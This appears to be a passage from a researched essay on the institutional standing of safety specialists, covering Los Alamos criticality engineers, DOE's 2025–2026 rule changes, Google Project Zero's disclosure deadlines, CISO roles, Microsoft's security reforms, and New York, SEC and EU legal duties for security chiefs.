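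This objection applies more to new construction than to the measures that raised the standing of people in existing plants. Training, peer reviews and a second senior operator are cheap compared with a two-year shutdown. But companies still looked for savings once the memory of 1979 had faded. In the mid-1990s, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined seven sites and found more people on shift than the rules required, at companies that were cutting their operating costs. None of the sites had used a systematic method to decide how many people it needed.

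## What happens when nuclear safety specialists are ignored or their posts removed?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run commercial reactors, but the Department of Energy oversees the plants that make US nuclear weapons and pays contractors to run them. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, one of these plants, nearly all the engineers in a small safety group left because they were frustrated with their managers. The laboratory later had to halt its main work with plutonium, partly because it had so few of these engineers. More recently, the department dropped a different kind of safety engineer from its rules.

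### What criticality safety engineers do

When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Most of the neutrons escape from a small piece of metal, but if someone puts too much plutonium in one place, enough of them hit other atoms to keep the process going. The metal then gives off a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. At least 60 of these criticality accidents have happened worldwide, killing 21 people, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017).

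Criticality safety engineers work out how much fissile material each workstation can safely hold, help technicians keep to the limits and respond when someone finds too much in one place. The safe amount depends on the material's shape and what surrounds it. Water slows and reflects neutrons, and the human body is mostly water, so a worker who reaches in to separate two pieces can trigger the chain reaction they are trying to prevent.

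An engineer needs about 18 months of training to qualify for this work and up to five years to become proficient, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017). The skill has few uses outside weapons work, and Los Alamos is remote, so the laboratory could not quickly replace anyone who left.

### How Los Alamos lost its engineers

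Los Alamos had years of warning. In 2005 a government review found that the laboratory's criticality programme did not meet the required standards because it relied heavily on specialists' knowledge instead of written evaluations. Two months after a consortium of private companies and the University of California then took over the laboratory, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that reviews safety at weapons plants, concluded that it had ten criticality engineers and needed more than three times as many. The laboratory's head of nuclear operations replied that it did not consider an accidental criticality "credible", although three people had died in such accidents there between 1945 and 1958.

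The Department of Energy offered the new managers millions of dollars in bonuses for meeting production deadlines. The managers promised to meet the safety standards by 2007, then 2008, then 2010, then 2011. The laboratory told the department that it had created a board to fix the problems, but in 2010 officials could find no record that the board had ever met.

On 11 August 2011, technicians placed eight plutonium rods side by side in a workstation to photograph them. This exceeded the workstation's limit by about 25%, despite a sign warning against too much material. A supervisor noticed and told a technician to move the rods apart, although the rules required everyone to leave and wait for the specialists. Other people in the room kept working. Doug Bowen, the laboratory's top criticality expert, got a call about 90 minutes after the discovery.

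Bowen told the Center for Public Integrity that an official from one of the contractors often said the laboratory didn't need a criticality safety programme. The official also said he could make more money by replacing the team with his own company's employees. Within about 18 months, 12 of the 14 criticality staff had left.

Bowen was one of the specialists in the dispute, and neither the official nor the company's new owner answered the reporters' questions. But other evidence supports his main points. In April 2012 a group of government experts reported that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management". Don Nichols, then a senior federal safety official, said people had "voted with their feet". We can be fairly confident that poor treatment drove many of them out, though nobody has published each engineer's reasons for leaving.

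### The halt in 2013

The plutonium building, known as PF-4, kept operating as it lost its safety staff. In mid-2013, four federal experts told Neile Miller that the laboratory lacked enough people who knew how to prevent a criticality accident. Miller was the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme. She recalled calling the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommending an immediate shutdown. He was reluctant at first, but halted the work within a day. By then only one junior engineer with the right qualification remained.

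The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) gave the laboratory more credit, saying that its director ordered the pause as a precaution because of concerns the laboratory and the government shared. Both accounts may be true, since McMillan gave the order and Miller says she pressed him to do it.

The laboratory itself identified five root causes of its recent criticality violations. One was the loss of staff and knowledge. Another was that management had "not yet fully embraced its commitment to criticality safety", so hiring more specialists alone would not have solved the problem.

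The engineers' absence then slowed the recovery. Staff had to check about 300 procedures and found that about 280 documents setting criticality limits needed changes. In November 2013 the laboratory reported that the workload of its criticality staff determined how fast the restart could proceed. It borrowed specialists from other laboratories and brought back retirees to teach new recruits.

An internal estimate put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day. If an engineer cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a full team of 27 would cost $6.75 million a year, about as much as five days of lost work at that rate. The comparison is rough because the daily loss fell when some low-risk work resumed within five months, but the shortage of engineers still cost far more than their salaries would have.

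The laboratory declared the restart complete in September 2016, but some of the most important work took longer. In June 2017, four years after the halt, it had not yet made a usable new warhead core and still lacked permission to process liquids containing plutonium. It had also missed 29 planned tests of cores from existing warheads.

### The replies and the later reviews

The laboratory referred reporters' questions to the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration said it expected its contractors to work safely. Its head, Frank Klotz, said Los Alamos had improved and that the agency had held the laboratory accountable. But James McConnell, the agency's top safety official, told a public hearing in 2017, "They're not where we need them yet."

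The financial penalties were weak. In 2015 the agency threatened to fine the contractors more than $500,000 but decided against it. The next year it paid them $10.7 million of a possible $14.4 million in profit for the category that included making and testing warhead cores. But the government opened the contract to new bidders, and Ernest Moniz, energy secretary until January 2017, said the safety lapses had contributed to that decision.

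Staffing recovered slowly. In February 2017 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that the laboratory had ten of the 27 fully qualified criticality engineers its work required. The board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018) used a target of 25.25 full-time posts, taken from the laboratory's own plan. It counted 11 fully qualified staff and 14 who were partly qualified or in training. Subcontractors provided some help. The board's staff thought existing work could continue safely if everyone followed the temporary precautions, but had little confidence that the programme would meet the standards in less than five years.

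The same review shows why more specialists might not be enough. Engineers can set a correct limit, but managers and technicians have to follow it when nobody is watching. On 16 August 2017 the board's staff watched a crew follow the rules while casting plutonium. The next day the crew skipped a required procedure and put too much plutonium in a workstation.

### Why their absence stopped production

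The criticality engineers had lost the argument inside the laboratory, but they could leave, and their skills were scarce. Their departure alone did not stop the plant. Production continued for 14 months after the government's experts reported the loss of trust. It stopped only when someone outside the laboratory, with influence over its director, insisted that the work needed these engineers. An AI lab that lost its safety researchers could similarly continue its work unless an outside body required their presence.

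Leaving is a poor way for safety engineers to make a plant safer. In the months before the halt, technicians were handling plutonium with almost no expert help, so they bore the risk the engineers had warned about. The people who know most about the hazard also can no longer observe it every day once they leave.

The crisis did raise the standing of some specialists. The government sent Jerry McKamy, one of its senior criticality experts, to advise the laboratory's director in person, and Bowen later took a leading role in criticality safety across the weapons programme. In both cases the federal government, not the contractor, gave the specialist more influence.

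### What a cognizant system engineer did

The Department of Energy required its nuclear facilities to have another kind of specialist, the cognizant system engineer, who had to know an assigned safety system thoroughly. Its *DOE O 420.1C Chg 3* (2012) required operating facilities to assign a qualified engineer to each active system important to safety, such as a fan that keeps radioactive dust inside a building. One engineer could cover several systems, and a complex system might need more than one.

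The engineer tracked the system's faults and repairs, looked for trends, read the manufacturer's warnings and started work to correct problems. If the fan's bearings failed three times in two years and a different crew made each repair, the crews might miss the pattern, but the engineer would see it and look for the cause.

The engineer also had to review and agree to design changes and to the procedures for operating, maintaining and testing the system, which amounted to limited sign-off authority. The order left each site to define the engineer's powers in detail, so an engineer's influence probably varied between sites.

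### How the requirement disappeared

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026. To meet the deadline, officials rewrote the department's safety directives and shared the new versions with the companies building the reactors but not with the public. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed the changes in January. By NPR's count, the department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. The department had published the new directives by late February, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

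The Department of Energy's order *Facility Safety* (2025) no longer required a named engineer for each safety system, though it kept much of the work that those engineers had supported. Companies still had to keep design documents current, review each system periodically and control changes to it.

The department told NPR that the requirement was an "unnecessary burden" and that other processes kept the reactors safe. Idaho National Laboratory's *Modernizing Regulation for Advanced Nuclear Energy* adds that the wider changes removed duplicate reporting and matched the depth of each review to the risk, so that experts could focus on more valuable work. This is a reasonable aim, since duplicate reporting leaves safety engineers less time to look for hazards.

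The number of deleted pages is also a poor measure of safety, because a short rule can be as strict as a long one. Some new reactors are meant to rely on passive features, such as cooling by natural circulation, which the old requirement did not cover. But a reactor with few active safety systems would have needed few of these engineers, so dropping the requirement would have saved little money.

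Critics objected to both the changes and the secrecy around them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the department was "taking a wrecking ball" to the system that had prevented another Three Mile Island. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair whom Trump fired in 2025, said the detailed rules had told companies how to comply and that removing them could make the requirements less clear. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, agreed that one radiation rule deserved reconsideration but wanted the public to see the changes first.

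Most of these criticisms concerned the package as a whole, and nobody has shown that a reactor without cognizant system engineers is more dangerous. The main argument for keeping these engineers is that a company can assign every task on a list and still have nobody who understands the whole system. Naval Reactors avoids that problem by making the same engineers responsible for both the technical requirements and safety.

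In August 2026, the Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026) extended the change to the department's other significant nuclear facilities, including weapons plants such as Los Alamos. The cognizant system engineer now appears only in the new order's list of abbreviations. The order also lets officials excuse a system from periodic reviews if its record indicates a stable, low risk. This could save effort on reliable equipment, but NASA also cut inspections after a run of successful shuttle flights.

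Criticality engineers kept more of their protection. The new order still requires a criticality safety programme that meets industry standards, unless the department approves an alternative. But a contractor no longer has to explain why it did not follow a recommendation in those standards.

### Changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Department of Energy's decisions can also affect commercial reactors. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use evidence from the department's demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. The NRC said it would still evaluate safety independently (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). How much the rule weakens the overall check will depend on how closely NRC staff examine work that the department has already accepted.

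Some NRC reviewers have been working at the Department of Energy on the experimental reactors. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, these reviewers must take unresolved technical concerns through the department's procedure instead of the NRC's process for staff who disagree. They can raise the concerns again if the design later comes to the NRC. The department also gave each company a team to speed up its application, and the team's members report directly to the energy secretary. The department says these teams have no authority over the safety reviewers, but a reviewer might still hesitate to delay a project that the secretary's staff are trying to speed up.

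Larger changes may follow. Another presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. A rule finalised in April 2026 changed licensing hearings without adding or relaxing safety requirements (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*). In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that proposed changes to licensing and oversight would also apply to existing plants.

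The April and October rules left unchanged both the personal licences that reactor operators need and the minimum number of operators on each shift. The licences are harder to abolish because an act of Congress, the Atomic Energy Act, requires the NRC to license operators. The agency sets the staffing minimums itself, so it could lower them as part of the wider revision.

### How durable is standing that rests on a rule?

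A safety post is easier to remove when fewer people have to agree:

| What the post rests on | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| An act of Congress | Reactor operators' licences | Congress |
| A federal regulation | Minimum number of operators on a shift | The NRC, usually after public comment |
| A departmental order | Cognizant system engineers | The Department of Energy, without public comment |
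| A contract | Engineers at sites whose contracts still include the old order | The department and the contractor |

The contracts delay the effect of the 2026 order, because contractors that agreed to the old requirements must follow them until their contracts are amended. Naval Reactors has stronger protection, because the order leaves the choice of safety practices there to its director, under powers that Congress has written into law.

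A rule that is hard to withdraw also protects posts that achieve little. When crews found the shift technical advisor unhelpful, the NRC could encourage companies to merge the post with another job. Congress might have taken much longer to make the same correction.

Even a firm rule does little if nobody enforces it. Los Alamos fell short of its criticality standards for eight years before the halt, and its managers felt free to treat the engineers as unnecessary. Their importance became obvious only when the government linked their absence to a shutdown.

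Once sites' contracts allow them to remove the post of cognizant system engineer, some may keep these engineers because operators and designers find them useful, while others may reassign them to save money. Comparing the two groups of sites would show how much of the engineers' influence came from the rule requiring them and how much from colleagues valuing their work.

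## Why are some security engineers stars while others are seen as a cost?

The criticality engineers at Los Alamos had scarce skills and little standing. Computer security has people in the same position, but it also has stars. Some security engineers search for flaws in software, present their discoveries at conferences and collect bounties that companies pay for reported flaws. Others, whom colleagues often call the "department of no", keep an organisation's defences working by installing updates, deciding who can use which system and proving to auditors that the company follows the rules.

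The two kinds of engineer have similar training, and some people do both jobs during their careers, so the difference in standing probably comes more from the work than from the people.

### Why a discovery brings more credit than a quiet year

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading another person's messages. An engineer who finds one can write a short program to demonstrate it, and anyone with the same software can run that program to confirm the flaw. The published report usually carries the engineer's name and a date.

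Defenders' successes are as hard to see as those of other safety staff. When an engineer deletes the account of an employee who left years ago, she may prevent a theft of customer records. Her manager knows only that the job took an afternoon and broke an old program that relied on the account.

People also notice defenders mainly when something goes wrong. A defender responsible for 10,000 computers may update 9,999 of them and suffer a breach through the last one, whereas someone who looks for flaws can fail for months and then make a reputation with one discovery. Defenders also make work for their own colleagues, whose goodwill they continue to need, while a flaw finder's report makes work for another company.

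A published discovery also helps the finder get another job. It is a personal credential, rather like the FAA appointments that some aircraft engineers held before Boeing began choosing its own approvers. Defenders can rarely publish their best work, because describing how a company fixed a vulnerability might help an attacker.

Few flaw finders become famous, and independent bounty hunters are paid only when they find a flaw. The fame of some flaw finders doesn't show that finding flaws is harder or more useful than maintaining defences.

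### Project Zero's deadline

Google created Project Zero in 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. When its researchers find one, they send a technical description to the company responsible for the software, which then has 90 days to release a fix. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.

Google's researchers had evidence of security flaws, but for more than a decade they had let vendors decide how quickly to fix them. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

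A deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix a flaw promptly. Suppose a fix would occupy two engineers for three weeks. Without a deadline, their manager can assign them to a new feature and put off the fix quarter after quarter. With one, the manager knows the date when customers, journalists and attackers will be able to read about the flaw. The vendor's own security staff can also cite that date when they argue for the fix, much as safety staff at a nuclear plant could cite the threat of a shutdown.

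Project Zero's researchers are also independent of most of the companies whose products they check. A manager at Apple can't lower their pay or give them a poor review, as Boeing's managers could do to approvers. The researchers are less independent when they check Google's own products, such as Chrome and Android, although they report those flaws through the same process an outsider would use.

The threat works only if vendors believe it. Early on, Project Zero published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after the companies missed the deadline, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). The team then allowed 14 extra days when a vendor had already scheduled a fix. But it rarely made larger exceptions, and by July 2025 Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases.

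### Evidence that the deadline works

By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities with a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, including those fixed during a 14-day extension that the team introduced in February 2015. Since then, vendors had fixed about 85% within 90 days and another 12% during the extension.

Google Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, and there was no comparison group of vendors without deadlines, so companies may have become faster for other reasons, such as better tools for sending out updates. Still, the contrast with the earlier decade is large, and the deadline probably explains part of it.

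Some vendors dealt with Project Zero's reports before reports that had no deadline. This is good evidence of the team's influence, but it also means that a more dangerous flaw reported by someone less famous might have to wait. Project Zero responds that other researchers should set deadlines too, so that vendors invest enough to fix everything important.

In July 2025 the team began a trial of naming the vendor and the affected product within about a week of reporting a vulnerability. Willis (2025) explained that the aim was to alert companies further along the supply chain. For example, a phone maker may have to wait for a chip company to write a fix before sending it to its own customers. Early notice lets the phone maker ask the chip company about the fix, which makes a delay harder to hide.

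### Does publication put users in danger?

Project Zero answered the objection that publishing an unfixed flaw helps criminals by saying that it usually published only one of several flaws an attacker would need. It added that turning its report into a working attack would take considerable skill, and that anyone with that skill could probably find another way in.

This reply depended on attacks being hard to build, and AI has made that easier. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now find flaws faster, and can work out what a flaw was almost as soon as a vendor releases the fix. A flaw the vendor keeps quiet about is therefore less likely to stay secret. She concludes that vendors need shorter deadlines, even though AI also makes a published flaw easier to exploit.

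When Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports, they warned that a sudden change could give attackers details of unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their processes. Some vendors might also conclude that the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. The team is shortening the deadline in steps, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It also removed the 14 extra days and, with a few exceptions, will now publish on the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

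The vendors' second warning applies to safety deadlines in general. People work harder to meet a tight deadline if they think they can. An outside checker who sets impossible deadlines may lose influence, because missing them becomes normal.

### The "department of no"

Ordinary security teams find flaws too, often with automatic scanners, but this doesn't make them stars. Venture in Security's *Security is not the department of “No”* describes a "scan-and-ticket" cycle. The security team scans the company's systems, records each problem as a task for another team, and waits. The other team has its own deadlines and may never fix the problem.

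Finding flaws is therefore not enough to gain influence. Project Zero sends vendors its reports with a public deadline, while an internal team's report goes into a queue that the receiving manager controls. The manager can leave it there without anyone outside the company knowing.

The essay argues that the nickname exaggerates what security teams can refuse. They can block a browser extension or require a second login step, because this disrupts the business little. When a security problem threatens a product launch or a quarterly sales target, executives make the decision and the security team at best advises them. The nickname survives because most employees run into the small refusals every week and never see the larger arguments that security loses.

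In some companies, though, executives can see how a security failure would threaten the business. A cryptocurrency exchange could lose everything in one theft, so its security team may be able to delay a product. Banks and healthcare companies also give security leaders more say, because a failed audit could bring heavy penalties.

Elsewhere, executives have some reason to treat security as a minor risk. The essay cites Adrian Sanabria, who has identified fewer than 30 companies that closed after a security incident. His count may miss small firms whose closures went unnoticed, but companies clearly fail more often from lack of demand for their products than from security incidents.

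However, the company's survival is a poor measure of the harm, because other people bear much of it. If hackers steal and publish a clinic's medical records, the clinic may recover within a year while its patients' secrets remain public.

The essay is one writer's opinion and draws on experience in product management as well as security. Interviews with security chiefs support its account for some of the companies sampled, but not most.

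### Four groups of security chiefs

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's computer security. For *Four CISO tribes and where to find them* (2017), McGraw, Migues and Chess interviewed 25 CISOs in person, from companies including Bank of America, Facebook, Goldman Sachs and Starbucks. They first chose their topics through telephone conversations, and they published an initial version in 2016 based on 12 interviews.

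They compared the companies on 18 features, such as the chief's relationship with the board, the security budget and the career path for staff. They then sorted the chiefs into four groups:

| How the company treats security | Companies | Access to the top | Budget | Careers in security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an enabler of the business | 5 | Chief influences the chief executive and board directly | Always enough for agreed work | Clear, with leadership training |
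| As technology | 8 | Chief influences the chief executive and board directly | Rarely a problem | Clear, but favour technical skill |
| As compliance | 7 | Chief deals with the chief executive and usually attends board meetings | Tight | Unclear |
| As a cost centre | 5 | Other managers filter the message | Inadequate | No obvious progression |

At companies that treated security as a cost centre, the head of security often sat several levels below the top executives and probably lacked the CISO title. The teams were too small even to meet compliance requirements. Business units could ignore the team's services, and the team could advise but probably not enforce. Some budgets included money for one expected crisis a year, even though the team that might prevent it was underfunded.

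These companies often charged business units directly for security, much as NASA's projects paid for their own safety analysis before the Columbia accident.

Technical brilliance helped security chiefs less than it helps people who find flaws. At companies that treated security as technology, chiefs had often risen through technical work and sometimes took on the hardest problems themselves instead of delegating them. McGraw and colleagues call this the "superman syndrome", citing a chief who sorted through reports of new threats at 5 a.m. At companies that treated security as an enabler, the chiefs acted like other senior executives, and many of the people who reported to them had non-technical jobs.

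Compliance requirements got some security chiefs money they would not otherwise have had, but could also limit their ambitions. Executives who had spent 10 cents when they needed to spend a dollar might feel generous spending 25 cents. Once the company passed its audit, they could easily decide that the work was finished.

### How much 25 interviews can show

Thirteen of the 25 chiefs worked at companies where money for security was rarely or never a problem, which counts against the idea that companies almost always treat security as a burden. But the researchers chose the companies themselves, and the ones they name are mostly large and well known. The researchers feared that very many other companies might treat security as a cost centre, which is a reasonable guess, but the interviews can't confirm it.

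The method has other weaknesses:

- The interviewers heard from the security chiefs, not from the designers and sales managers who decide whether to take their advice.
- The researchers both invented the groups and assigned each chief to one. They say the boundaries are imprecise, and they don't report whether an independent reader would have sorted the interviews in the same way.
- One of the 18 features is whether a company measures its progress with BSIMM, a scheme for assessing software security that came from the researchers' own earlier project. A company could run good security without it.

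The study also can't show whether a good budget raises a security team's standing or the other way round, because both helped define the groups. The interviewers saw plenty of evidence that a company may need a crisis to leave the cost-centre group. Microsoft's history fits that pattern, although Microsoft was never short of money or skilled security staff.

### Microsoft's first attempt in 2002

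After a series of damaging computer worms, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" in January 2002. He told them to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose. Microsoft then stopped developing its core software while engineers looked for flaws.

Stopping work was expensive, so employees had good reason to believe that Gates meant it. Developers could see that new features were waiting for security reviews. The halt also gave them time for security work, which a memo alone would have added on top of their existing deadlines.

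Microsoft later turned this emergency effort into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to consider possible attacks while designing a product, test the code as they wrote it, and pass a final security review before release. A security adviser checked whether the team had met the requirements. If the team and the adviser could not agree on how to handle an unmet requirement, the team had to fix the problem or take the dispute to senior executives.

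This gave the adviser sign-off authority, but executives could overrule a refusal. The adviser's influence therefore depended on how often they did. If they nearly always allowed the release, product teams would soon learn to wait for the appeal.

### The breach of 2023

In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including senior US officials. They forged credentials with a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. Replacing old keys is routine maintenance, and a review of new software before release might not have caught Microsoft's failure to replace this one.

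GeekWire reports that in April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major incidents, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee reforms closely. Microsoft had also disclosed that January that Russian hackers had entered its executives' email.

The criticism suggests that the reforms of 2002 had not lasted, or had not covered the right work. Between 2002 and 2023, Microsoft went from mainly selling software that customers ran on their own machines to also running huge cloud services, which need constant maintenance. Even a company with excellent flaw finders and a strict release process can neglect an old key.

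Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in late 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if this delayed new features. Microsoft also placed a deputy CISO in each product group. This put a senior security person close to the designers, as Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld had wanted for safety engineers at NASA. However, the deputies' independence would depend on who controlled their pay and promotion.

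Paul Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* was sceptical of Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. It points out that the company halted development in 2002 but did not do so this time, though it adds that Microsoft seemed sincere about improving. A halt shows that executives are willing to miss a launch date, whereas extra security work can fit around the launch schedule.

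### Linking security to pay

From August 2024, Microsoft required every employee to set a security goal and discuss progress with a manager in regular performance reviews. The reviews affect bonuses, but the company didn't say by how much. Kathleen Hogan, who ran human resources, said the goal was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", but an employee could easily treat it as one by promising to complete the annual training and doing nothing else.

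A review of Microsoft executives' security work would determine one-third of the part of their bonuses based on individual performance, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*. The board's compensation committee would carry out the review, with advice from an outside party that Microsoft did not name.

Fintool's *Satya Nadella* lists a target cash bonus of $7.5 million for the chief executive for the year to June 2025, with 30% depending on operational results in security, products and customers, and culture. If security made up a third of that part, it accounted for 10% of the target bonus, or $750,000. That would be a larger share than product safety had in Boeing executives' annual awards in 2022, which was about 4%, but most of Nadella's pay comes in shares.

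Microsoft's directors scored the operational part at about 152% of target, compared with 117% for financial results. The operational score combines security with other goals, so it doesn't show how well the directors thought Nadella had done on security. Outsiders would learn more from a separate security score and the reasons for it.

Linking everyone's pay to security can make security more important without raising the standing of security engineers. A developer with a security goal has more reason to ask a specialist for help, which should give the specialist more influence. But the developer's manager might take credit for the improvement and still regard the specialist as support staff. Applications to join the security teams would be one sign of whether the specialists' standing had risen, as Dulac and colleagues suggested for NASA's technical authority.

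Microsoft can also withdraw the security goal whenever it likes. In 2024 security joined two existing company-wide priorities, one of them diversity and inclusion. By December 2025 Microsoft had dropped diversity as a compulsory part of performance reviews, according to SightsIn Plus' *Tech Giant Microsoft Ends Mandatory D&I Scoring for Employees* (2025). Because the security goal rests on company policy, it is easier to remove than the nuclear safety posts that rest on federal rules.

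Microsoft's security chief still has a high formal rank. Nadella (2026) announced in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that Hayete Gallot was taking over as head of security in February 2026, reporting directly to the chief executive. She had most recently run customer experience at Google Cloud. Her predecessor, Charlie Bell, chose to return to hands-on engineering and help improve the quality of Microsoft's products.

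### What Microsoft has done since

Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, put the maintenance work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. Their salaries alone would come to about $4.2 billion at the US median pay for software developers. The real figure could be quite different, because many of Microsoft's engineers work outside the United States and the company decides what counts as security work.

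Microsoft spent far less on encouraging people to report flaws responsibly. Lift's *Microsoft reforça segurança digital com novas capacidades para proteger clientes* (2026), a Portuguese press release, puts the figure at more than $17 million. So although flaw finders may be more famous, most of the money goes to defenders. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

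The latest progress report came out in July 2026. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) lists the following results, among others:

- Login protection that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords, covered 99.97% of the combinations of users and devices at Microsoft.
- The company had closed off public access to more than 732,000 resources, such as stores of data.
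- It had removed 1.4 million unused applications.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress.

These numbers can help defenders by giving executives something to praise besides an uneventful year.

Counts are also limited evidence of safety, because removing 1,000 harmless applications raises the count more than fixing one very dangerous one. The hackers in 2023 needed only one key, so the last 0.03% of logins might matter more than the rest. Microsoft also chose the measures and reported the results itself, and it has a reason to emphasise the ones that look good. An independent team trying to break in would be a harder test.

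### AI makes finding flaws easier and fixing them more urgent

AI systems have greatly increased the number of flaws that reach engineers. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in some software where it used to find a few a year. The team no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed, which is partly why it moved to a simple deadline.

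A vendor that receives four reports a year and takes the full 90 days to fix each one would have about one open at a time. At three reports a week, it would have about 39. If the deadline fell to 30 days, it would have at most about 13 open, but its engineers would still have to finish three fixes a week, with much less time for each.

Microsoft has seen AI speed up discovery as well. It built a system that examines a cloud service's code together with its network and its settings for who can log in, looking for weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. Security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so they waste little time on false alarms, but almost every finding is a real problem they have to deal with.

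If an AI system can find a serious flaw in an afternoon, the difference in standing between finders and defenders could narrow, because a single discovery should bring less fame than it did when an expert needed months. Companies will probably depend more on people who can repair software quickly without breaking it, or design it so that a whole type of flaw can't occur. But executives could instead blame defenders for a growing list of unfixed problems.

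More work also doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. Some of the new reports need a skilled engineer, but companies can automate many simple repairs. Microsoft already uses automation to patch about three million vulnerabilities a month in containers, the standard packages that many cloud programs run in.

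## Do legal duties strengthen a chief security officer's position?

A company can't drop a legal duty the way Microsoft could drop its link between security and pay. Lawmakers have three main ways to make companies listen to a chief information security officer (CISO). They can require companies to have one, require the CISO to report to the board, or hold someone personally liable for failures. The effect of personal liability depends heavily on who is liable.

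### New York's required post, report and signature

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. It issued a cybersecurity regulation in 2017 and strengthened it in 2023. *Cybersecurity governance*, a section of the regulation in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires each covered entity to designate a chief information security officer (CISO), who "shall report in writing at least annually to the senior governing body", usually the board.

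The report lets the CISO bypass the managers who filter bad news at companies that treat security as a cost centre. It also leaves a record, so if a CISO warns in March that a payment system is out of date and thieves break in through it in October, the directors can't easily claim that nobody told them. But a manager might still press the CISO to soften the report before the board sees it.

A company can create the post without giving it much influence, because the CISO may work for an affiliate or an outside supplier. A small insurer may get better advice from an expert with 20 other clients than from a full-time employee it can barely afford. But an outside expert is less likely to hear about a new product while the company is still designing it.

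Each year the company must also tell the department whether it materially complied with the regulation. Its highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign the statement, according to a summary by Big I New York, a trade association for insurance agents. A company that did not comply must list the requirements it missed, describe the failures, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that it has fixed them.

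The signature gives the CISO some bargaining power. Suppose the regulation requires a second login step for remote access, and the finance director refuses to pay for it at two branches. The CISO can decline to certify compliance. The chief executive must then find the money or sign a document telling the regulator what is missing. Replacing the CISO with someone more agreeable would not help, because the chief executive would still be signing a false statement. The CISO's signature is still weaker than a Boeing approver's, because a bank can keep trading after admitting that it does not comply.

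Control over spending is harder to guarantee by law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quoted a version of the regulation that requires the CISO to have "adequate authority", including the ability to direct sufficient resources to security. At the end of 2023, the clause that created the post did not include those words, so the firm was probably quoting an earlier draft. The CISO in the example can't order the spending, though they can embarrass the finance director.

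### Making investors and directors pay attention

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, took a less direct route. In a rule adopted in July 2023, the SEC (2023) required public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, how the board oversees them and which managers are responsible. Companies must also report a material incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The deadline is four business days after the company decides the incident is material, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site.

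The company's lawyers can't make that decision without knowing what the attackers took and whether they are still inside the network. The security team usually has the best information, so the rule makes senior managers more dependent on the CISO during a crisis. The rule probably helps the CISO less in a quiet year, when a company can reuse most of the previous year's description.

The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies disclose their directors' expertise in cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*. Directors who understand security are better able to tell a serious warning from a routine request for money, so the decision may have left CISOs with fewer allies on the board. But a company could have met the requirement by appointing one expert, and the other directors might then have left the subject to that person.

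The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, places the main duty on the people above the CISO. Article 20 requires member states to ensure that management bodies, such as boards, approve security measures, oversee their implementation and "can be held liable for infringements". Members of these bodies must also take training. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability. At the most important organisations, authorities can seek to have the chief executive temporarily barred from managerial functions if other enforcement fails.

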